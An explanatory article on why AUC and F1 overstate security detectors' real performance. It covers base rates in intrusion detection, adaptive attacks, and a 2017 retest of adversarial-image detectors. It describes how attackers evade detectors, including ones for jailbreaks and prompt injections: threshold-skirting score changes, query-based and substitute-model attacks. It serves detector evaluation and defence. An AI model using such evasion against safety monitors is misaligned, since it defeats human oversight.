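# Why AUC and F1 mislead for security detectors: test-set accuracy and performance under adaptive attack

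## How detectors are scored and what an attacker can change

A security detector is a program that examines an input and decides whether to treat it as malicious. Antivirus engines do this for files, spam filters for email and intrusion-detection systems for network traffic. Newer detectors look for deepfaked images, text written by a language model, or prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document or web page to hijack an AI system that reads it. Most of these detectors are machine-learning models. Their developers usually evaluate them on a test set, a fixed collection of inputs with known labels, and summarize the results with AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often written AUROC), F1 or both.

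A detector with a correctly measured AUC of 0.98 can still fail to stop any attacks, even though a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing has 0.5. AUC averages performance over thresholds that the operator will never use and over attacks that nobody designed to beat this particular detector.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector of this kind computes a score for each input, a single number that should be higher when the input is more likely to be malicious. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags everything that scores above it. On a test set each input then lands in one of four groups: true positives (TP, malicious and flagged), false negatives (FN, malicious and missed), false positives (FP, harmless and flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless and passed). The standard rates are ratios of these counts:

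- true-positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TPR, also called recall or detection rate, is the share of malicious inputs the detector flags. FPR is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. An operating point is a threshold together with the TPR and FPR it produces.

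TPR and FPR are each computed on one class of input, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision and F1 change with the base rate, the share of inputs that are malicious. For example, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.879 whose precision was 0.076 when 2% of the inputs were attacks.

Suppose a detector's scores for harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for malicious inputs follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. At a threshold of 2.33, the detector flags 1% of harmless inputs and catches 75% of malicious ones. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.1% has to raise the threshold to 3.09, which lowers the detection rate to 46%. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detection rate is 24%.

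Security detectors need very low false positive rates (FPRs) because they make so many decisions. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, report from conversations with antivirus specialists that the tolerable rate is around one in 10,000 or below. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) describes a surgical robot monitor that makes 15,850 decisions per hour of a procedure, so a 1% FPR would mean roughly 160 false alarms an hour.

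If half the test set is malicious, the invented detector has an F1 of 0.85 at the 2.33 threshold. A developer who searches for the threshold with the best F1 will choose one near 1.45 and report an F1 of 0.93, but at that threshold the detector flags about 7% of harmless inputs.

### The ROC curve and AUC

Every threshold gives one pair of values, an FPR and a TPR. Plotting TPR against FPR for all possible thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, which starts at the corner where the detector flags nothing and ends at the corner where it flags everything. AUC is the area beneath it:

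AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR)

There is a second way to read the same number. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a detector:

AUC = P(malicious score > harmless score) + ½ P(the two are equal)

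In their worked example, one reader rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. That makes 58 × 51 = 2,958 possible pairs of a normal and an abnormal scan. They gave a pair one point if the abnormal scan had the higher rating and half a point for a tie. The total was 2,642 points, and 2,642 / 2,958 is 0.893, exactly the area under the reader's ROC curve when straight lines join its points. This equivalence needs no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. In the invented example, the difference between a malicious and a harmless score is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the detector's AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is 0.983.

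Since AUC is an area, each range of false-positive rates contributes in proportion to its width. The region below a 1% false-positive rate, where many operators have to stay, is one hundredth of the axis. A detector that catches nothing in that region can still reach an AUC of 0.99, and in general a detector with zero detection up to a false-positive rate of α can have an AUC as high as 1 − α. Škvára and colleagues' main criticism is that the integral weights every threshold equally, though most thresholds are far from the one a practitioner cares about. Among other remedies, they study computing the area only up to a chosen false-positive rate. They found that measures weighted towards low rates matched practitioners' needs better.

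*A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019), a paper on finding intruders in records of computer activity, points out that a detector that places all the attacks at ranks 900 to 1,000 in a list of 200,000 items has an AUC above 0.995. An analyst reading down from the top would go through some 900 harmless items before reaching the first attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap, even with no attacker adapting to the detector. For one family of jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules), they found an AUC of 0.918 but a detection rate of 0.2% at a 5% false-positive budget.

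### An attack that raises the AUC

Suppose the operator runs the hypothetical detector at the 2.33 threshold, with 1% false positives and 75% detection. An attacker then alters the malicious inputs so that they still do their damage but all score 2.30, just below the threshold. The detection rate falls to zero even though the AUC rises.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
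| TPR at 1% FPR (threshold 2.33) | 75% | 0% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR (threshold 3.09) | 46% | 0% |
| F1 at threshold 2.33, half the inputs malicious | 0.85 | 0 |
| Best F1 at any threshold, half the inputs malicious | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.989 |

The pair-counting definition explains the last row. A score of 2.30 is higher than 98.9% of harmless scores, so each malicious input still ranks above the harmless input in 98.9% of its pairs. It gets through anyway because the detector flags an input only if its score reaches the threshold. On the ROC curve, the attacked detector's true positive rate stays at zero until the FPR reaches 1.07%, then jumps to 100%. Nearly all the area under the curve remains, but the operating point is in the small part that was lost.

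The AUC rose only because the attacker also raised the scores of the malicious inputs that were already below 2.30, about a quarter of the total. This improved the ranking but gained the attacker nothing. If the attacker moved only the inputs that the detector was catching, detection would still be zero, and the AUC would drop from 0.983 to 0.977, which is too small a change to make anyone suspect that the detector had stopped working.

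If the operator lowers the threshold to 2.29, the detector catches every attack and its false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. The best-F1 figure of 0.99 describes the detector at this threshold. But the attacker can then lower the score to 2.28, and the exchange continues until the attacker cannot lower the score any further without spoiling the attack. If that floor is 1.0, catching every attack means flagging 16% of harmless inputs; if it is 0, the detector is close to useless. An evaluation therefore needs to find how low the floor is, and a test set of attacks made before the detector existed provides almost no information about that.

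### Average attacks and the best attack

The example rests on a general difference between two quantities. Write s(x) for the score of input x, t for the threshold, and D for the distribution of malicious inputs in the test set. The detection rate on the test set is an average over D:

static TPR = E over x from D of [ 1 if s(x) > t, otherwise 0 ]

An attacker who wants to achieve what x achieves is not obliged to send x. There is some set A(x) of variants that would serve the same purpose and that the attacker could find within a budget of time, money and attempts. The detector stops this attacker only if it flags all of them:

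TPR under attack = E over x from D of [ 1 if s(x′) > t for every x′ in A(x), otherwise 0 ]

As long as A(x) includes x itself, TPR under attack can never exceed static TPR, but nothing about D limits how far below it can fall. AUC and F1 are also summaries over D, so neither guarantees a minimum level of performance under attack.

Small changes in score can sharply reduce detection while barely moving the AUC. Suppose the attacker can lower any score by at most 1 point, and does so only where that brings an input under the 2.33 threshold. Detection falls from 75% to 37%, while the AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.980. If the limit is 2 points, detection falls to 9% and the AUC to 0.978. Now suppose instead that the attacker can't control the score and can only rewrite the attack, with each rewrite getting a fresh random score from the original malicious distribution. The 75% detection rate on the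 test set applies to a single attempt. The chance that the detector flags ten in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so an attacker who needs only one success in ten tries gets it 94% of the time. That figure would be lower in practice because real rewrites resemble each other, and an operator may be able to block a sender after the third alarm.

More random testing doesn't show how a detector will perform under adaptive attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so in practice the tester cannot tell it from a system that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

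*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about scores computed by an attacker, who is guessing whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues write of average-case accuracy that "this is not what matters in security", and they compare two imaginary attacks to show why. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and flips a coin for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Their average accuracy is identical, but the first is a serious breach and the second is practically useless. AUC is no better a guide. The first attack has an AUC of only about 0.51, lower than that of a real attack they tested that identified no one at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

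They recommend reporting TPR at a low, fixed FPR, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. For detectors, this addresses the choice of threshold, but the test set still contains the same attacks. The invented detector's TPR at 1% FPR is 75% on its test set, and it will still be 75% there after an attacker has reduced the real rate to zero. Škvára and colleagues found a milder version of this problem without an adversary: when the anomalies used for validation had different statistical properties from those in the final test, none of the measures that rely on labelled anomalies was informative, including the low-FPR ones. A convincing evaluation therefore needs better attacks as well as a better metric.

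### Static tests, adaptive attacks and attacker access

A static evaluation tests a detector on a fixed set of attacks that were made without that detector in mind. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the specific detector being tested. Running a published attack algorithm unchanged is common and can be mistaken for adaptive testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) objects to this as much as to fixed attack sets, because an algorithm that ignores the defence may fail where a person could quickly find a way around the problem. The paper proposes the standard used in cryptography, where the tester assumes that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limitations. It accepts that some defences are secure because breaking them takes too much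 computation, but a day on a GPU cluster is not enough to qualify.

How strong an attacker to assume is debatable. Assuming unlimited resources is reasonable for a detector that guards something valuable, but not for a bulk spam filter, since an attack that costs a few dollars per message isn't worth sending. A claim of robustness should therefore state the attacker's budget. "No attack found in 1,000 queries without access to scores" is a weaker claim than "robust", but other people can check it.

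An attacker's knowledge of the detector matters as much as their resources. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's internals, including the model's parameters, and can directly calculate which small changes to an input would lower its score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Among black-box attacks, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the detector's numerical output, from decision-based attacks, which use only its final verdict.

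In the invented example, an attacker who can read scores learns that a change lowered an input's score from 3.1 to 2.9, and can keep making similar changes. An attacker who sees only decisions learns very little from that change, because both versions are flagged. Once some version passes, however, the attacker can search along the boundary between flagged and passed, so hiding the scores slows an attack but does not rule it out. NIST notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also use few or no queries by training a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge of its internals, and relying on the attack to work on the real detector. In many realistic cases, which NIST labels grey-box, the attacker has partial knowledge. They may know the type of model but not its parameters, or have data similar to what the developers trained it on.

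An attacker's access to a detector is different from how well the attack is adapted to it, although papers tend to conflate the two. A tester with full white-box access can still run an attack that ignores half of the defence, and a criminal who sees only the detector's verdicts can adapt very well by hand. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation algorithms.

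White-box tests are useful even when no real attacker will ever have the parameters, because they give the tester the best chance of finding the worst case. A detector that withstands them should withstand attackers who know less. But a detector that survives a decision-only attack may still fail against an attacker who knows more or makes more queries.

### What AUC and F1 are good for

AUC is useful during development, when there is often no threshold yet and choosing one for each candidate would mix up the quality of the feature with the luck of the threshold. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* used AUC for this reason. The developers injected malicious commands of varying size into the robot's control system and, for each configuration, looked for the smallest injection at which the AUC reached 0.9. The paper also states that "AUC is not a deployment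 figure", because a few clean recordings with very high scores can force the threshold up while leaving the AUC untouched.

AUC also varies less on small samples because it uses every pair of positive and negative examples in the test set. Hanley and McNeil estimated it from only 109 scans with a standard error of about 0.03. TPR at 0.1% FPR needs far more data. With 1,000 harmless examples, the threshold depends on a single one. A team with a small data set therefore has good reason to look at AUC first when testing whether a new feature helps. Tehabsim and colleagues, who argue for testing at low false-positive rates, keep AUC as a complementary measure of ranking.

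The risk is in assuming that methods rank the same at the operating point as they do by AUC. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) compares ways of detecting unsafe inputs from a language model's internal activity without training on unsafe examples. The methods it proposes had the best AUC of the unsupervised methods on four of six language models and were close behind on the other two. The paper also reports that the order was less uniform when methods were ranked by TPR at 5% FPR.

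F1 summarises a detector's performance at only one threshold. It is a sensible measure when misses and false alarms matter about equally and the test set has the same share of attacks as the traffic the detector will face. It also leaves out true negatives, which is useful when harmless inputs are so common that a detector could achieve high accuracy by flagging nothing. Škvára and colleagues object that practitioners in anomaly detection usually care about precision or recall and seldom about both equally. An F1 score without its threshold and base rate is also hard to use, because readers cannot work out from it how many harmless inputs the detector flags.

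A static test does fairly represent the many attackers who reuse old attacks and never learn which detector they face. Nasr and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about defences that fail, grant that detectors are cheap to deploy and block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attempts. For these attacks, the detection rate on a recent test set is a reasonable forecast of what the detector will stop, if it is measured at the threshold the operator will use.

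## Network intrusion detection: scores when attacks are rare

AUC and F1 can mislead even when no attacker adapts. If attacks are rare enough, a detector with excellent scores will raise far more false alarms than genuine ones. The classic statement of this problem concerns intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic or computers' activity logs for signs of a break-in. Some look for signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Both kinds examine enormous numbers of events, nearly all harmless.

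### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) starts with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber all the sick people. Most people guess a much higher figure because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

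The same calculation gives a detector's precision. Let p be the base rate. Genuine alarms make up a share p × TPR of all events, and false alarms make up a share (1 − p) × FPR. Bayes' rule then gives:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

It is easier to see what matters if the formula is rewritten as a ratio:

genuine alarms / false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

Because TPR can't exceed 1, an operator who wants at least half the alarms to be genuine needs an FPR no higher than about the base rate of attacks.

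Axelsson applied this to an imaginary site with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. With an FPR of one in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of them, precision is still 58%, so the detection rate has little effect. The FPR has a much larger effect. If each group of ten records is treated as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, and an FPR of one in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms against at most two true ones, which gives a precision of about 2%.

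The hypothetical detector from the previous section would do badly at this site despite its AUC of 0.983. To lower its FPR to one in 100,000, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 4.26, where the detector catches 10% of attacks. Even then, only 17% of its alarms would be genuine.

It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. In the longer version of the paper, published in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he used research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

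Axelsson also compared the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been genuine. But the best signature-based system in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency, came close to the required performance, as did a detector that modelled sequences of system calls. Axelsson concluded that the standard was very demanding, but that nobody had proved it unattainable.

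The weakest part of the argument is the base rate, which Axelsson acknowledged was a subjective estimate. It also depends on what counts as one event. The same break-in could be one session among thousands or a few packets among millions, and an FPR per packet means something different from an FPR per session. Grouping related alarms would also help an operator. The formula still holds, but an FPR is hard to interpret until the developer says what the detector counts.

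### One detector at five base rates

At a threshold of 1.5, close to the one with the best F1 on a balanced test set, the hypothetical detector has a TPR of 93.3% and an FPR of 6.7%. The table shows the results of the precision formula at this threshold.

| Share of events that are attacks | False alarms per genuine alarm | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 | 93% | 0.93 | 0.983 |
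| 10% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.74 | 0.983 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 12% | 0.22 | 0.983 |
| 0.1% | 72 | 1.4% | 0.03 | 0.983 |
| 0.002% (Axelsson's site) | 3,600 | 0.03% | 0.0006 | 0.983 |

The detector is identical in every row, but its F1 falls from 0.93 on a balanced test set to 0.03 on a network with one attack per thousand events. F1 therefore depends on the share of attacks in the test set as much as on the detector. A developer could raise it just by adding more attacks of the same kind to the test set. F1 scores from two papers are not comparable if their data sets have different shares of attacks.

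AUC, by contrast, does not depend on how rare attacks are, because it compares malicious and harmless inputs one pair at a time. It stays at 0.983 even though the operator now has 72 false alarms to clear for every genuine one. This makes AUC a fair way to compare detectors across data sets, but it does not show whether any of them is usable.

A better threshold recovers some of the loss. With one attack per thousand events, this detector's highest possible F1 is 0.41, at a threshold of about 3.35. At that threshold, a little under half of its alarms are genuine, but it misses 64% of attacks.

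Real data show the same effect. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) tested six standard machine-learning models as detectors of cryptojacking, the hijacking of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. No public data set of cloud cryptojacking exists, so they used two general intrusion data sets instead. One was DS2OS, a record of traffic between internet-connected devices, with 104,381 normal events and 3,005 attacks in the test portion. Five of the six models caught about 97% of the attacks with an FPR of 3.8%. That is roughly 2,900 true alarms and 3,900 false ones, a precision of 0.43.

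These models have an F1 of 0.59 for attacks, the version defined in the previous section. Many papers instead compute one F1 for attacks and another for harmless traffic, then average them. A plain average gives 0.79, and weighting by the number of events in each class gives 0.97 because most events are harmless. On the second data set, NSL-KDD, attacks and normal traffic are about equally common, and the weighted F1 is nearly the same as the attack F1. A base rate of 2.8% is still high for attacks. With one attack per thousand events, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2.5%.

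The study also found that very high scores on such data can be misleading. With all the original features, one model reached an attack F1 of 0.999 on DS2OS, largely because the attacks had happened in blocks of time and the model could identify them from the timestamp. On NSL-KDD, accuracy was above 99.5% when Chakravorty and Elsayed split the data at random, but 77–80% on the official test set, which includes types of attack that are absent from the training data but were not designed to evade the models.

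### Metrics that include the base rate

*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) compared the measures that researchers had proposed in response to Axelsson. One was expected cost, which assigns a cost to each missed attack and each false alarm and weights them by the base rate. The best operating point has the lowest expected cost. As attacks become rarer, this point moves towards an FPR and a TPR of zero, and eventually it is best to switch the detector off. For the hypothetical detector at a threshold of 1.5 and a base rate of 0.1%, switching off is better when catching an attack is worth less than the cost of handling 72 false alarms. A government network with many analysts might accept that many false alarms for each attack caught, but a small company probably would not.

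Operators rarely know these costs. An alternative called intrusion detection capability does not require them. It measures how much an alarm, or the absence of one, reduces uncertainty about whether an attack is under way, as a fraction of the initial uncertainty. Cárdenas and colleagues objected that operators cannot easily relate this quantity to their work, and their own example supports the objection. For one detector from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, with a base rate of 6.52 × 10⁻⁵, the measure was highest at a TPR of 67% and an FPR of 0.028%. By Bayes' rule, only about 14% of the alarms at that point would be genuine, which is hard to guess from the reported capability of 0.46.

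They proposed plotting TPR against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate, and called this an intrusion detection operating characteristic, or IDOC. It resembles an ordinary precision-recall curve, except that the evaluator chooses the base rates instead of taking one from the test set. An operator who thinks that between one event in 1,000 and one in 100,000 is an attack can read off the detector's precision at each TPR across that range. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, presented nearly the same plot under the name B-ROC curve, with one minus precision on the horizontal axis so that good detectors appear in the top left corner, as on a ROC curve.

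The case for these axes is that people can interpret them. If one event in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches every attack, an FPR of 0.1% gives a precision of 9% and an FPR of 0.5% gives 2%, though both FPRs sound low. Precision should also be reported with TPR, since a detector can achieve near-perfect precision by flagging almost nothing.

### An intruder who shifts the error rates

An IDOC curve still assumes that the TPR and FPR from the test will hold in use. Cárdenas and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their intruder knows everything the evaluator knows, including the ROC curve, the chosen operating point and the estimated base rate, and can change three quantities within limits. Attacking more or less often changes the base rate. Sending harmless traffic crafted to set off alarms raises the FPR. Inventing new attacks, or disguising old ones as normal activity, lowers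 the TPR. If α is the largest share of harmless events that the intruder can turn into false alarms, and β the largest share of attacks that the intruder can make undetectable, the worst-case rates are:

- worst-case TPR = TPR × (1 − β)
- worst-case FPR = α + FPR × (1 − α)

At a threshold of 3.09, the hypothetical detector catches 46% of attacks with an FPR of 0.1%. If one event in a thousand is an attack, its precision is 32%. If the intruder then disguises half the attacks, attacks half as often, and triggers false alarms on another 0.1% of harmless events, detection falls to 23% and precision to about 5%.

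The paper recommends comparing detectors by their cost against the worst intruder within the limits, rather than their cost on the test data, and choosing the operating point for that case. This can change which detector looks best. For example, an anomaly detector may need a larger α than a signature-based one because unfamiliar harmless activity also triggers it.

Cárdenas and Baras worked through a small case in which the intruder controls only how often to attack. The detector is poor, with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 50%, and misses and false alarms are treated as equally bad. If the operator follows the alarms four times in five and otherwise assumes that nothing is wrong, the chance of an error is exactly 40% at any attack rate. That error rate is high, but the intruder cannot raise it by attacking more or less often.

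The framework includes no method for finding α and β, and its designers admitted that estimating them "is not an easy task". Measuring β requires an adaptive attack, so the framework is best used to work out the consequences of such an attack after a tester has carried it out.

### What security papers report

These proposals had limited influence on practice. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. More than half the papers used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable because they ignored constraints such as rare attacks or the need for few false alarms. The reviewers recorded the base-rate fallacy separately, as a mistake in interpreting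 results, and marked it as present in 10% of the papers.

They also surveyed the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 69% agreed that unsuitable measures are common in security research, and 77% said the same of the base-rate fallacy. Most (62%) thought unsuitable measures are easy to avoid.

Arp and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial data set in which harmless inputs outnumber malicious ones by 100 to 1. The ROC curve looks excellent, with a TPR of 99% at an FPR of 1%. But at those rates the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones, so its precision is only about 50%, as the precision-recall curve for the same scores shows. With one attack per thousand events, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of 9%.

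Another of their experiments shows that accuracy can barely change even when a detector misses much more malware. They trained an Android malware detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, while the detection rate fell from 96% to 85%. F1 showed the decline more clearly, falling from 0.97 to 0.89. The results differed partly because the detector had learned to recognize which store an app came from.

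For rare attacks, Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall, but caution that both can mislead if the test set contains too many attacks. In that case they prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures agreement between predictions and labels using all four counts of correct and incorrect decisions. They consider AUC useful for comparing methods, preferably computed only up to a tolerable false positive rate.

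*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that accuracy and F1 are misleading when one class is rare, and that AUC and MCC are often more stable. Stability helps when comparing results across data sets, but it is a drawback for an operator because the workload changes with the base rate. MCC, unlike AUC, also changes with the base rate. For the hypothetical detector at a threshold of 1.5, MCC falls from 0.87 on a balanced test set to 0.11 with one attack per thousand events.

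Recent surveys suggest that reporting habits have changed little. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) counted the metrics in 231 experimental studies for *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, a review since extended to June 2026. The results cover only defences that use generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing synthetic data, though most of the work concerns detection.

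| Metric | Share of the 231 studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% |
| Precision | 75% |
| Recall | 73% |
| F1 | 71% |
| AUC | 28% |
| False-positive rate | 28% |

Studies now commonly report precision, but in NSL-KDD, the data set that these studies used most often (50 of the 231), about half the events are attacks. Precision measured on it therefore describes a network where attacks are that common. Of the 200 publications in the wider review that were mainly about detection, 179 specified no particular threat, and none of the 289 publications showed a defence working over a sustained period in real use.

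Narrower reviews describe similar gaps. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), on industrial control systems, found that papers commonly reported F1 and AUC but rarely reported false alarms per unit of time or alerts per incident. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) found papers that used ROC AUC but none that used the area under the precision-recall curve.

Some papers do not contain the numbers needed to calculate precision. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, tried to recover the TPR and FPR from 21 articles on intrusion detection with quantum computing methods. They succeeded for five, although they could not obtain the full text of six others. They found no explicit target for a low FPR in the 15 articles whose methods they could examine. In one of the five,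 the quantum method roughly halved the FPR of a conventional model, from 6.9% to 3.3%, with almost the same detection rate. Even so, with one attack per thousand events, about 97% of the quantum method's alarms would be false.

Some recent work restricts AUC to the range of false-positive rates that operators can use. *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (2026) reports a partial AUC over low false-positive rates, because a system with a high rate may block legitimate traffic. Its other main metric is an F1 score that gives equal weight to harmless traffic and each type of attack, but this score still depends on the mix of traffic in the test set.

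## Detectors of adversarial images: ten methods retested in 2017

Cárdenas and colleagues left open how to estimate β, the share of attacks that an intruder can make undetectable. Research on adversarial images has measured a similar quantity and found it to be nearly 1 for many detectors.

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. For example, an altered photograph of a truck still looks like a truck to a person, but the classifier labels it a frog. The attacker usually finds the alteration by optimisation, with white-box access to the classifier.

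Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label adversarial images correctly, and most of these attempts failed. Several groups then turned to detecting tampered images and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. They assumed that adversarial images differ from natural ones in some measurable way.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images. They used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes). CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify. Their undefended classifiers correctly labelled 99.4% of MNIST test images and 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images.

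They tested the detectors against three attackers:

- An unaware attacker tries to fool the classifier and does not know that a detector exists.
- A fully informed attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and tries to fool both it and the classifier.
- A partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker has to work on a substitute model.

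The 2017 retest measured distortion as well as the success rate. Distortion is the distance between the original image and the altered one (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, so a detector is useful if evading it takes changes large enough for people to notice.

### Two detectors that caught 98% of attacks

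Three of the ten detectors were neural networks trained on examples of attacks, and two of these took the image itself as input. For one, the developers added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to the digit classifier and retrained it. For the other, they left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to separate natural images from altered ones.

Against the unaware attacker on MNIST, the eleven-label network detected 98.5% of attacks and correctly classified half of those it missed. The separate network detected 98%. The attacks used test images that neither network had been trained on, so both detectors had generalised well by the usual standard of machine learning.

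The fully informed attacker then beat both detectors every time. The original attack searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner extended its objective so that the detector also had to accept the image. For the eleven-label network, they only had to attack the retrained network instead of the old one. For the separate detector, they combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with eleven outputs and attacked that.

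Mean distortion rose from 2.05 on the undefended classifier to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other, an increase of 10–13%. The partly informed attacker did almost as well. Carlini and Wagner split the training data equally between attacker and defender, and found that 98% of attacks on the attacker's substitute model also fooled the eleven-label network. The success rate was the same without the defence, and the distortion was only 4% lower.

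Both detectors also performed poorly on CIFAR-10, though their developers had made no claims about that dataset. They could detect 70% of the unaware attacker's images only by also flagging 40% of natural images.

### The other eight detectors

The table gives the results for all ten methods. Figures are for MNIST unless marked otherwise, and the last column compares distortion with that needed to fool an undefended classifier.

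| What the detector or defence does | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" label to the classifier | 98.5% detected | All attacks succeed, 10% more distortion |
| Trains a separate network on images | 98% detected | All attacks succeed, 13% more distortion |
| Trains a network on the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81% detected at 28% FPR | Defeated, 34% more distortion |
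| Looks for unusual statistical components in the image | Detects attacks on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Defeated |
| Classifies using only the main statistical components | No separate figure | Easier to fool than an ordinary undefended network |
| Looks for unusual components in the inner layers | 62% detected at 37% FPR | Unnecessary |
| Compares whole sets of images statistically | No detection, even with 100 images | Unnecessary |
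| Measures how typical an image is of its class | Detects attacks on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Defeated, 86% more distortion |
| Checks whether random changes to the network alter the label | 75% detected (95% on CIFAR-10) | 98% of attacks succeed, 80% more distortion |
| Blurs the image before classifying it | Stops 80% of low-confidence attacks | Defeated, no extra distortion |

Some of these detectors had looked good because their developers tested them on weak attacks. The network that reads the classifier's inner layers detected 99% of images from two simple, early attack algorithms. Against the stronger algorithm that Carlini and Wagner used, it detected 81% and flagged 28% of natural images, even though the attacker did not know the detector was there. The retest itself may explain part of this gap. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild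 them, and they found this one very hard to train.

The detector based on unusual components relied on a real difference between natural and adversarial images, but the difference came from the MNIST data set. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. Typical attacks change those pixels slightly, which makes the adversarial images easy to spot. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them. Similarly, the detector that measured how typical an image is of its class worked fairly well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of adversarial images as more typical than the originals.

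The most resistant detector classified each image 30 times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and flagged the image if the results varied. Carlini and Wagner's first fully informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They traced the failure to an objective that was hard to optimise. They then wrote another that required the image to fool many randomly altered copies of the network, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, but people still could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken.

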